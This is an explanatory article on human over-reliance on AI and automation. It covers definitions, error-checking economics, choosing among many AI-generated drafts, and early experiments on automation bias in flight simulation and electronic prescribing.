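# Human over-reliance on AI assistance and the evaluation of machine-generated outputs

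## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting a machine's incorrect output when the person's own judgement, or a check, would have done better. Research on it grew out of aviation and healthcare, which relied heavily on automated tools early on. The problem now also occurs in ordinary office work, because people who use AI increasingly judge machine-produced work, such as answers, summaries and changes to programs, instead of producing it themselves.

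Evaluating AI output takes two rather different forms. Suppose a charity's fundraiser asks an AI system whether a donor's gift qualifies for tax relief, and the answer is yes. The fundraiser can go wrong by accepting a false yes or rejecting a true one. Suppose the same fundraiser then asks for an appeal letter and receives fifty drafts. Hardly any of these is simply right or wrong. The fundraiser may settle for the first tolerable draft when a much better one is further down the list, mistake polish for substance, or send the best draft when all fifty repeat the same error about the charity's work. A long list may also cause choice overload, in which the number of options itself makes people choose worse or feel less satisfied.

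### The terms

Reliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude that may lead to it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two because an observer can see and measure behavior.

Definitions of over-reliance vary in strictness. Liu and colleagues use a loose one, "users accepting incorrect LLM recommendations", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. They also cite a stricter one, which adds that the person would have chosen better alone. A doctor who follows a wrong reading of a scan that no colleague could have read better has had bad luck, and only the loose definition counts this as over-reliance. But the strict definition misses errors that the person could have caught by checking. The fundraiser who knows no tax law could not do better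 than the machine from memory but could look up the rule in two minutes, which is why the definition above mentions a check.

Under-reliance, the opposite error, is rejecting or needlessly correcting an output that is right. Earlier automation researchers called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. One person can make both errors on different outputs, so appropriate reliance is not a midpoint between them.

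Automation bias, one way people come to rely too much on machines, is the use of a machine's cue in place of one's own search for information. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, quote the standard definition, which divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. A radiologist makes an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the software did not flag it, and an error of commission by ordering a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software did flag it.

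Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach had 260 people review job applicants' scores that appeared to come from an algorithm, and some of these people saw biased scores. When asked directly, about 60% of that group had not noticed the bias, yet the group as a whole changed more scores than the people who saw unbiased ones. Correcting a machine's outputs is therefore separate from understanding what is wrong with the machine, and a study that measures only one can mislead about the other.

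Automation complacency occurs when people become less vigilant in monitoring an automated system, typically one that has been reliable, and so miss its failures. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) write that clinicians are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, several tasks compete for their attention, and their shift is nearly over. In their hypothetical example, a usually dependable diagnostic system is used on a kind of patient missing from its training data and reports a low risk of cancer with its usual confidence. The busy clinician, who has seen it get hundreds of cases right, stops considering alternatives.

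Researchers use the terms complacency, automation bias and over-reliance inconsistently. Challen and colleagues' summary table, for example, describes complacency as giving a system's predictions more weight than they deserve, which is closer to over-reliance. It is useful to treat complacency as reduced attention, automation bias as a shortcut in gathering evidence, and over-reliance as the act that either can produce. It is seldom possible to tell from a wrong final answer whether complacency or automation bias led to it.

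### Four outcomes and a worked example

A person can follow or override advice, and the advice can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses names from earlier work for them: correct adherence (following right advice), detrimental adherence (following wrong advice), corrective overriding (rejecting wrong advice) and detrimental overriding (rejecting right advice).

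Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 90 right. A user who accepts everything also scores 90. A second user is more sceptical and overrides 15 answers, of which 6 were wrong and 9 were right:

| | AI right (90 cases) | AI wrong (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| User follows | 81 correct adherence | 4 detrimental adherence |
| User overrides | 9 detrimental overriding | 6 corrective overriding |

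The second user ends with 81 + 6 = 87 right answers, having relied less on the machine and done worse. The user showed what looks like decent judgement, overriding 60% of the machine's wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones. But right answers outnumbered wrong ones nine to one, so the 15 overridden answers included 9 right ones and only 6 wrong ones. On yes/no questions, overriding improves the score only when more than half of the overridden answers were wrong. The share must be higher still on open questions, because a person can correctly reject a wrong answer and then replace it with another wrong one.

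The acceptance rate, which is the easiest thing to count, therefore does not measure over-reliance by itself. The second user accepted 85 of 100 answers. Another user with the same rate could have scored 95 by overriding all 10 wrong answers and 5 right ones, or 75 by overriding 15 right answers and no wrong ones.

The final score is also a poor diagnostic. A person who overrides 3 right answers and catches no errors also scores 87, but would need quite different help from the person in the table. Mishra and colleagues make the same point about human-AI teams in general, whose accuracy can improve because people tell good advice from bad or merely because they accept more of the good advice. To separate the two, a study has to report both how often people followed the wrong answers (4 in 10 in the table) and how often they overrode the right ones (9 in 90).

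Mishra and colleagues applied the finer measure in an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs and written specifications. Some participants also saw what the system had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the advice more often than those who could not see the agreement. When the conclusions disagreed, seeing the disagreement did not change people's decisions. The researchers made the advice right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed, so agreement did not indicate that the advice was more likely to be right. The display made people more compliant but no better at spotting errors.

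Counted case by case, the user who accepted all 100 answers over-relied up to ten times. As a policy, though, accepting everything beat the second user's judgement, and it would be a mistake only if a better way of checking was available and practical. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The second user's result is a small example, with 87 correct answers compared with the machine's 90 on its own.

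This arithmetic does not apply neatly to the fifty drafts, because a person who must pick one accepts 2% of them however well they choose. For an option set (the group of alternatives from which someone chooses), the usual measure is selection accuracy, meaning how closely a person's ranking of the options matches the order of their true quality. Researchers often express it as a correlation, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. True quality is harder to define for an appeal letter than for a tax question, which has a correct answer. It could mean the money the letter raises, an expert's opinion or a panel's average rating, and these need not agree.

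### Why better models leave the question open

As AI systems improve, their errors become rarer, but those that remain are hard to catch. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The paper also measured how often a model would get a whole family right on four tries at each question, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

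Part of that drop occurs because sixteen chances to fail add up even when each is small. But a model that lacked some skill would tend to fail all four variants together, and the failures were mostly isolated, which should worry users. Among the twelve best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed only one question and solved the other three on every attempt. A user who sees a system answer one question correctly has therefore learned rather little about how it will do on the next, even a nearly identical one.

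People's own sense of difficulty is also a poor guide to where models fail. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each original question without aids. Across question types, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and did well on counting objects and reading text in images, where the models were weakest. Many model errors are therefore easy for a person to catch at a glance, but the person has little reason to look for them. In about 40% of the failures the researchers examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

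Overriding the model on instinct would not solve the problem. People correctly answered 91% of the original questions that stayed in the final test, and this overstates their accuracy because the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of the four people solved. If human and model errors are unrelated, a person who disagrees with one of the best models on such a question is more likely to be wrong than the model is. The test also overstates how often models fail in daily use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

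It would help if models warned users when they did not know an answer, but models differ widely in how readily they do so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models 3,000 factual questions that they may decline to answer (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so it measures how often a model guesses when it does not know (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*). In September 2026, the firm reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In late October the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three weeks later, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial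 Analysis, 2026) reported a higher rate of 59% for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

These percentages are shares of the questions a model did not get right, not of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, which is under 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right, but its net score of 67, roughly right answers minus wrong ones, implies about 12 wrong answers per 100. A user who accepted every answer offered would be misled about 7% of the time by Carbon and about 13% of the time by Fable, even though Fable got more questions right. The questions are hard, and models should do better on ordinary requests. Still, users need to know how often the answers a model offers are wrong, which headline accuracy does not measure.

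Better models also increase complacency because they produce longer runs of correct answers. Such runs are the first condition for complacency that Challen and colleagues list.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers use laboratory experiments to measure what share of errors real reviewers catch, because theory can only work out the consequences of an assumed share. They plant the errors themselves so that they know which answers are wrong. In a typical study, Liu and colleagues gave 77 people, mostly young and recruited from two universities, a chatbot whose replies contained plausible falsehoods, then measured how far these falsehoods carried over into the participants' quiz answers, article summaries and trip plans. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and set the time limits so that they would need it. This built in some of the reliance being measured, so the rate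 of copied errors in the study is not an estimate of the rate in an office.

The team also recorded clicks, scrolling and pasting, because a final answer looks the same whether a person weighed the chatbot's claim or pasted it unread. Some participants hesitated, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted its false claim.

Randomised trials in schools and workplaces come closer to normal conditions, but they are often short, and people offered a tool may barely use it. Surveys reach many more people but rely on what they report about themselves. Surveys also make it hard to separate cause from effect. If heavy users of AI score lower on a test of critical thinking, the tool may have weakened their judgement, or people with weaker judgement may have relied on it more.

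Workplace records capture real decisions with real stakes, but they often show that an employee overrode a recommendation without showing whether the recommendation was right. Without that information, nobody can fill in the four cells of the table above. Court cases and incident reports establish, sometimes in detail, that an error got through, but they cover only errors that somebody eventually caught and don't count the times checking worked.

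## What theory predicts about checking and choosing

Checking an AI system's output takes time, and if the system is good, most checks find nothing. A check is worth making when the chance of an error, times the chance that the check finds it, times the loss avoided, exceeds the value of the time spent checking. The loss avoided is the harm the error would have done later, minus the effort of fixing it now.

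### When checking pays

Suppose the charity's fundraiser can check an answer in 3 minutes, the check finds 80% of errors, and each error caught saves 30 minutes. If 20% of answers are wrong, a check saves 0.2 × 0.8 × 30 = 4.8 minutes on average, so it is worth making. If 2% are wrong, it saves 0.48 minutes on average, which is less than the 3 minutes it takes. The break-even error rate is 12.5%.

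Below that rate, accepting answers unchecked is sensible. At a 2% error rate, a fundraiser who checks 100 answers spends 300 minutes to save 48. One who checks nothing will accept about two wrong answers. Both count as over-reliance because a check would probably have caught them, even though skipping the checks was sensible. We therefore can't conclude that people rely on a machine too much from the number of wrong answers they accept, unless we also know how long a check takes and how much time a wrong answer wastes.

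A tool's accuracy alone therefore does not determine whether it saves time. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, compares the effort of checking an output with the effort of producing it. Checking a date that a system has copied out of a form takes a glance, so the tool saves time even if someone reviews every output. In work that is mostly judgement, reviewing a decision takes nearly as much effort as making it, so reviewing every decision uses up the time saved. The paper advises buyers to ask whether a system's citations are traceable and whether it can indicate when it is wrong, because both affect how long review takes.

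People can also decide how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which an error takes κ minutes to find on average, so the probability of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The best policy is to keep checking until the probability that the draft still contains an undetected error falls to κ/(c − R), where c is the later loss from a missed error and R is the effort of repairing one now, both measured in minutes. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so the threshold is about 0.85%.

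If a draft has a 10% chance of containing an error, this worker checks for about 12 minutes. If the chance is 1%, they check for less than a minute. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better AI system makes the work faster but doesn't reduce this share until the system's error rate drops below the threshold and the worker stops checking. The exact figure depends on how the worker is assumed to search. If the worker instead stops at the first error found, 0.60% of drafts go out with an error when the system errs 30% of the time and 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time, so slightly more errors get through with the better system.

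All of this assumes that the worker knows the error rate. In Lijo's example, someone who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted (provided the true rate is above 8.5%). Someone who overestimates the rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes.

Lijo tested how false confidence affects an AI reviewer that checked the figures in short briefs against company filings. When its instructions understated the drafting system's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but it shows the predicted pattern of faster and worse work.

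Learning the true error rate takes many checks. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, someone must audit 352 drafts and find no errors. Each check adds evidence about how often the system fails, which is a reason to check now and then even when the chance of catching an error would not justify the effort. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when a person should interrupt an AI agent during a long task, similarly argues that as agents improve, checking serves less to catch errors and more to keep trust accurate.

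### Costly errors and other people's losses

The argument for skipping checks depends on errors doing little harm. At a 2% error rate, the 3-minute check is worth doing if an error is worse than losing about three hours. At 0.1%, the threshold is 62.5 hours. An appeal letter that misstates the charity's work to ten thousand donors could easily do more harm than that, so even a very reliable system would need checking before the letter went out.

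Averages are also a poor guide when one loss would be ruinous or permanent. *When Should Users Check?* measures losses only in time, but it proposes exploring mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. Its examples of serious errors include permanently deleting a file and emailing the wrong person.

A second exception arises when other people bear some of the loss. At the 20% error rate, a check takes 3 minutes and saves 4.8. If the fundraiser loses only 10 of the 30 minutes that an error wastes, because colleagues deal with the rest, a check saves the fundraiser only 1.6 minutes. The fundraiser is then better off skipping it, but the charity loses a net 1.8 minutes per answer.

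*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system and not check. In the default example, the system succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. The worker's effort is subtracted in full from the worker's payoff, and 30% of it is subtracted from the institution's. If a worker would spend 3 units of effort on the task and is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile, handing the task over unchecked raises the worker's expected payoff from 1.5 to 3.1 and lowers the institution's from 6.6 to 4.9.

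In this model, a worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in skill can switch a worker from one to the other. A better AI system can lead some workers to delegate too much. Huang and colleagues get these results without assuming any bias or misjudgement. A worker who skips checks for these reasons looks just like one who has become complacent, but a reminder to stay alert would do little for someone who has correctly worked out that checking is not worth the effort.

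An employer could reward people for catching errors, but the reward has to grow as errors become rarer. At a 20% error rate, the fundraiser's check catches 0.16 errors on average, so a reward worth 19 minutes' pay per error caught covers the effort. At 2%, it has to be worth more than three hours' pay. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by the operations researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this "human-AI contracting paradox", in which organisations find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI systems as the systems become more reliable.

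### Picking the best of many

When the fundraiser has to choose among many appeal letters, what matters is how good the chosen one turns out to be. Suppose that the letters' true quality and the fundraiser's judgements of it both follow bell curves (more exactly, that they are jointly normal) and that the correlation between them is r, the selection accuracy. Measure quality in standard deviations above the pool's average. Then:

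expected quality of the pick = r × expected maximum of N draws

The expected maximum is how far, on average, the highest of N random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean. It is about 1.54 standard deviations for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The fundraiser picks the letter with the highest judged quality, but because judgments contain error, each standard deviation of judged quality corresponds, on average, to only r standard deviations of true quality.

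A careful reader with r = 0.6 who chooses from 10 letters gets one worth 0.6 × 1.54 = 0.92. A hurried reader with r = 0.3 who chooses from 100 gets one worth 0.3 × 2.51 = 0.75. A pool ten times as large therefore gives a worse result if it halves selection accuracy. To break even, the hurried reader would need an accuracy of about 0.37. Even choosing from 1,000 letters at r = 0.3 would yield 0.97, only slightly more than the careful reader gets from 10.

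The formula does not assume that accuracy falls as the pool grows. If accuracy holds steady, more options always help, though by less and less. Experiments are needed to test whether people judge less accurately when they have more to read.

The formula also predicts the winner's curse, in which the top-rated option looks better than it is. With 100 letters and r = 0.3, the top letter's rating is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean rating, but its true quality is only 0.75 standard deviations above the mean quality. A letter can come top because it is good or because the reader overrated it, and in a large pool the reader has many chances to overrate one.

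Smith and Winkler (2006) studied the same effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The reference page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which someone estimates the values of three options, all truly worth zero, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option can expect to be disappointed by that amount. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper's figures, the disappointment still shrinks as the options' true values get further apart.

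If the fundraiser judges every letter equally well, the top-rated letter is still the best choice among the new drafts, despite the winner's curse. The curse matters when the fundraiser compares that letter with one from outside the pool. Suppose last year's letter is known to be 1 standard deviation better than the average new draft. The top new draft, rated 2.51 standard deviations above average, looks much better, but its expected quality is only 0.75 standard deviations above average, so the charity should send last year's letter again.

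### Repeated ideas and the effective pool

The number of draws in the formula is the number of independent draws. If an AI system writes the same letter twenty times in slightly different words, the letters count as one draw, though the fundraiser still has twenty to read.

In an early example, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics. They listed the titles of earlier ideas in the prompts and told the model not to repeat them. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its text scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of similarity with any earlier idea on the topic. Only about 200 ideas per topic remained, and each new batch contained a smaller share of new ones. If duplicates are as good as the ideas they repeat, the expected maximum falls from about 3.6 for 4,000 independent ideas to 2.75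 for 200, a loss of about a quarter from a 95% smaller pool. The bigger problem is the time that duplicates waste for anyone who has to read all 4,000 ideas.

Duplicate rates vary with the task, the prompt and the measure. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, asked GPT-4 for products that college students might buy for under $50. They used how often ideas repeated to estimate how many distinct ideas a prompt could ever yield, much as ecologists estimate a fish population from how often they catch the same fish again. They estimated about 3,700 ideas for a basic prompt and 4,700 for one that told the model to draft short ideas, make them bolder and more varied, and then write them up. The similarity cut-off was again 0.8, but different software scored similarity, so these totals are not directly comparable with the 200 research ideas.

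Options can also resemble each other without being duplicates. Suppose half of the variance in the letters' quality comes from something all the letters in a batch share, such as the same account of the charity's work. The fundraiser cannot select on a feature that every letter has, so the expected maximum for 100 letters shrinks by a factor of √0.5, from 2.51 to 1.77, which is about the expected maximum for 16 independent letters.

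A less varied pool can still be the better one if its average quality is higher. The expected quality of the pick is the pool's average, plus r times the expected maximum times the standard deviation of quality in the pool. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the average and the spread. The study compared 200 product ideas that business students produced in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4. Half of the GPT-4 ideas came from a prompt that included six successful earlier ideas. About 20 college-age people rated each idea by how likely they were to buy the product.

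Average purchase intent was 40% for the students' ideas, 46% for GPT-4's ideas from the plain prompt and 49% for its ideas from the prompt with examples. The spread was similar in all three groups. When two pools have the same spread, the one with a modestly higher average has a much larger share of the top ideas, and GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas.

These were top ratings, not top sales, so the winner's curse applies to them as well. Terwiesch and colleagues also had an AI system rewrite the students' ideas in its own style. The average rating barely changed, which suggests that polished writing did not explain GPT-4's lead. But different people rated the original and rewritten versions, and the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.53. If rewriting left each idea's appeal unchanged, a panel's average rating would correlate at about 0.73 (the square root of 0.53) with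 the idea's underlying appeal to people like the raters. A single person's rating would presumably have a lower correlation.

GPT-4's ideas were much more alike than the students'. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two ideas was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 to 0.43 for GPT-4. Yet GPT-4's ideas varied in quality no less than the students' did, and the student ideas least like anything GPT-4 proposed tended to interest buyers less. The ideas GPT-4 missed in this study were therefore mostly weak ones. This might not hold when the aim is a rare breakthrough, or when the charity needs several letters that would not all fail for the same reason.

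The researchers tried several ways to make the pool of ideas more varied. On their diversity score, which is one minus average similarity, the students reached 0.77 and the original GPT-4 0.59. Mixing ideas from four companies' models raised the score to 0.76, as did giving GPT-4o, a later model, a series of random characters to play, such as a nursing student on night shifts. Telling GPT-4o twice to make each idea bolder lowered its score from 0.68 to 0.58, and many of the bolder ideas involved scents. Asking it for one idea at a time in 100 separate conversations scored lowest, at 0.45, because each conversation lacked the earlier ideas. The newest model tested dates from February 2025, so the ranking of models is outdated.

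Generating more ideas with GPT-4o also helped, although someone then has to choose among them. As the number of ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.55 to 0.48, and it was still falling at 1,000.

### Two explanations of choice overload

So far the fundraiser has read every option and picked one. A person whose accuracy stays the same should never be worse off with more options, because they can ignore the extra ones. Choice overload therefore needs a separate explanation, and two recent models explain it differently.

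Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, explain it by fear of regret. A person faces a row of closed boxes, each of which holds a prize or nothing, and must pay to open any of them. The person doesn't know the odds, so they choose the plan that minimizes their worst possible regret. Regret is the gap between what they end up with and what they would have got had they known where the prizes were.

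Suppose a single box may hold a prize worth 10, and opening it costs 1. Opening an empty box wastes 1, and leaving a full one shut forgoes a net gain of 9. If the person opens the box with probability α, the expected regret is α when the box is empty and 9(1 − α) when it is full. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at α = 0.9.

With several boxes, the person can also regret opening the wrong ones first. Auster and Che prove that the worst case is always a needle in a haystack, in which at most one box holds a prize. As the costs of opening the boxes become equal, the chance that the person starts searching approaches (u − c)/(u + (n − 1)c/2), where u is the value of the prize, c the cost of opening a box and n the number of boxes. In the example, the chance is 0.9 for one box, 0.62 for ten and 0.49 for eighteen. From twenty boxes on, it is zero, because finding a single prize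 among twenty takes 10.5 openings on average and the prize is worth only 10. In the worst case at that point, a prize certainly exists, but the person gives up because nothing indicates where to begin. Someone facing fifty unranked drafts of similar length is in the same position.

Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2026), in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*, attribute the difficulty to comparing the options instead. They represent a person's preferences as probabilities, one for each option, and measure the person's uncertainty as the entropy of those probabilities, in bits. They define satisfaction as the maximum possible entropy for N options, log₂ N, minus the observed entropy, so it is high when the person clearly prefers one option and zero when every option seems equally good.

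The model assumes that a person can properly compare only m options. Up to m, each extra option makes a clear favourite more valuable. Beyond m, the person has no view on the extra options, and their preferences become more even. In the paper's illustration, where m is 6, the favourite among six options has a probability of 0.77 and satisfaction is 1.33 bits. With twelve options, the favourite's probability falls to 0.14 and satisfaction to 0.04 bits.

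The researchers tested the model on 240 students, who rated between 4 and 24 mugs. The students' agreement that they would have bought their first choice peaked at 12 mugs, and so did the model's satisfaction score when calculated from their ratings. This support is limited because the students' agreement measures commitment to a favourite more than satisfaction, and because the decline follows from the model's assumption that preferences flatten beyond m. When the researchers let a few favourites keep high probabilities in a large set, satisfaction no longer fell.

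The two models differ on what would help. Suppose people have a large set of drafts that all take equally long to read, and every draft is then made slower to read, some much slower than others, without changing how good the drafts are or how easy they are to compare. In Auster and Che's model, the uneven reading times give people a place to start, so more of them should begin reading even though every draft takes longer. The entropy model doesn't include search order or reading time, so it gives no reason to expect an improvement. It predicts a benefit from making the drafts easier to tell apart, for example with a one-line summary of how each differs from the rest. An experiment would need to record both whether people start reading and how satisfied they are with what they choose.

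## Early experiments on people supervising automation

Someone who skips a check may have decided that it was not worth the time, as in the models of checking, or may have stopped paying attention without deciding to. By 1976, NASA's reporting system for aviation incidents had a category for lapses of attention. Its coding manual defined complacency as self-satisfaction that could make a pilot less vigilant, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Investigators attach such labels after an incident, so a label does not prove that complacency was the cause. Psychologists began to measure the effects of complacency in the laboratory in the early 1990s.

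### Steady automation and missed failures

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the first, which Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, 24 adults used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while software watched four dials for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, and the software detected and fixed most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, and warned them that the software was not completely reliable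 and that catching its misses was their job.

In one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of the group and 9 of 16 for the other half. In the second group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The alternating-reliability group was soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions the software missed, while the constant-reliability group continued to catch far fewer. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The constant-reliability group then improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group.

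People whose software missed seven malfunctions in every block were no better at catching them than people whose software missed two. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from the steadiness of the software's reliability, not its level. The researchers had predicted an effect of steadiness from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view of a device that people form when they first encounter it and that each similar encounter reinforces. They tested only two levels of reliability, though, both far below that of a modern aircraft system.

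The constant-reliability group watched the dials less closely than the other group, but the two groups did equally well with the joystick and the fuel. They also faced the same number of software failures on average. Closer watching had no drawback that the researchers could measure, although it may have taken more effort.

### Silence and wrong instructions

People also miss things when they have no machine to rely on, so a study of automation bias needs a comparison group that does the same job unaided. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes such an experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew a similar simulation, in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that was meant to announce each event and the correct response. Across 100 events, the aid was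 right 88 times, gave no prompt 6 times and gave a wrong instruction 6 times. The students knew that it could fail in both ways and that their gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events. Students without it, who had to watch for everything themselves, missed an average of 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the screen, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all 6.

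Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it, because its prompts were useful on the many ordinary events. But the aid alone was right on 88 events, so the students improved on it very little. They responded correctly to 5.64 of the 12 events on which it failed, but incorrectly to 4.97 of the 88 it handled correctly.

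### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. In the cockpit simulation, a person who saw the software deal with one malfunction after another would probably come to expect it to fail less often. The joystick and the fuel need constant action and the dials seem not to, so the person would look at the dials less often. Eventually the software would miss a malfunction while the person was looking elsewhere.

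A person who misses a failure may learn nothing from it. In the 1992 set-up, the green light stayed on during a software failure, the fault cleared by itself after ten seconds, and only a correct key press produced feedback. Someone who had missed five failures had therefore seen much the same display as someone whose software had never failed, and had no new reason to look at the dials.

The best evidence for this account is that the effect disappeared when Parasuraman and colleagues made watching the dials the only task. People then caught the software's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. A separate experiment in the 1992 report found that people tracked the target better when software took over one of their other tasks, which suggests that automation does free attention, although the benefits generally shrank with practice. Parasuraman and Mouloua (1996)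 found that people detected few automation failures during their first 40 minutes, but significantly more after ten minutes of monitoring by hand.

Other results fit less well with the idea that people shifted their attention to another task. The students in Skitka's experiment tracked the target no better with the aid than without it, and they found the job just as difficult. If they did move attention from the gauges to the joystick, it did not improve their tracking. Some of their attention may have lapsed instead.

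These students also did not think the aid was more reliable than it was. It announced 94% of events, and they later estimated about 81%. Under the checking models, people who overestimate a system's error rate should check too much, but these students checked too little. Lower expectations of failure may therefore work more through a habit of not looking than through a belief the person could report. Students who said that the aid had let them offload responsibility did make more errors of both types.

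### Looking but not seeing

People can look at information without taking it in, so making them look is not a complete remedy for inattention. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier experiments on industrial and flight automation in which some participants called up all the information they needed to see that the automation was wrong, and followed it anyway. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing", meaning that the person looks at the contradicting figure but does not grasp its significance.

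A study of professional pilots suggests how expectation might contribute to over-reliance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This is only indirect evidence that expectation affected what they perceived during the flight, because they were reporting from memory. But it does mean that a person's sincere statement that they checked is weak evidence that they did. A computer log of someone opening the right document is not much better evidence, because they may not have compared the document with the machine's answer.

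### Wrong alerts in electronic prescribing

In medical experiments, participants read a case and made a decision instead of watching dials, which was closer to office work. Lyell and colleagues asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was clearly unsafe for that patient. For some patients, the prescribing software gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For others, it correctly flagged the unsafe drug, and for the rest, it flagged a safe drug instead. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always double-check them in a drug reference built into the software.

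| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students missed the unsafe drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Students left out a safe drug they should have prescribed | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The first row shows omission errors and the second commission errors, as shares of the cases in each condition. Without alerts, the students missed about half of the unsafe drugs, so the task was hard for them. When software meant to check for errors failed to flag the unsafe drug, they missed more than three quarters. The same cases also contained a false alarm, which may explain part of this increase. A student who had just dealt with one alert may have felt that the problem was solved. The experiment cannot separate this effect from reliance on the software.

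The students made about 1.0 prescribing errors of all kinds per case without alerts, 0.4 with correct alerts and 1.7 with incorrect ones. If these rates stayed the same however often the alerts were wrong, the software would reduce errors overall as long as fewer than about 46% of cases had incorrect alerts. A hospital could therefore be right to install alerts that sometimes cause serious mistakes.

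These results also complicate the attention account. Lyell and colleagues note that most researchers in the field had thought automation bias occurred only when people did several tasks at once. Their students had one task, and interrupting them made no significant difference to how often they made these errors. The researchers suggest that the difficulty of verifying the machine's output may also matter. Someone with attention to spare may still defer to an alert if checking it means searching a drug reference for an interaction they don't fully understand.

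### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

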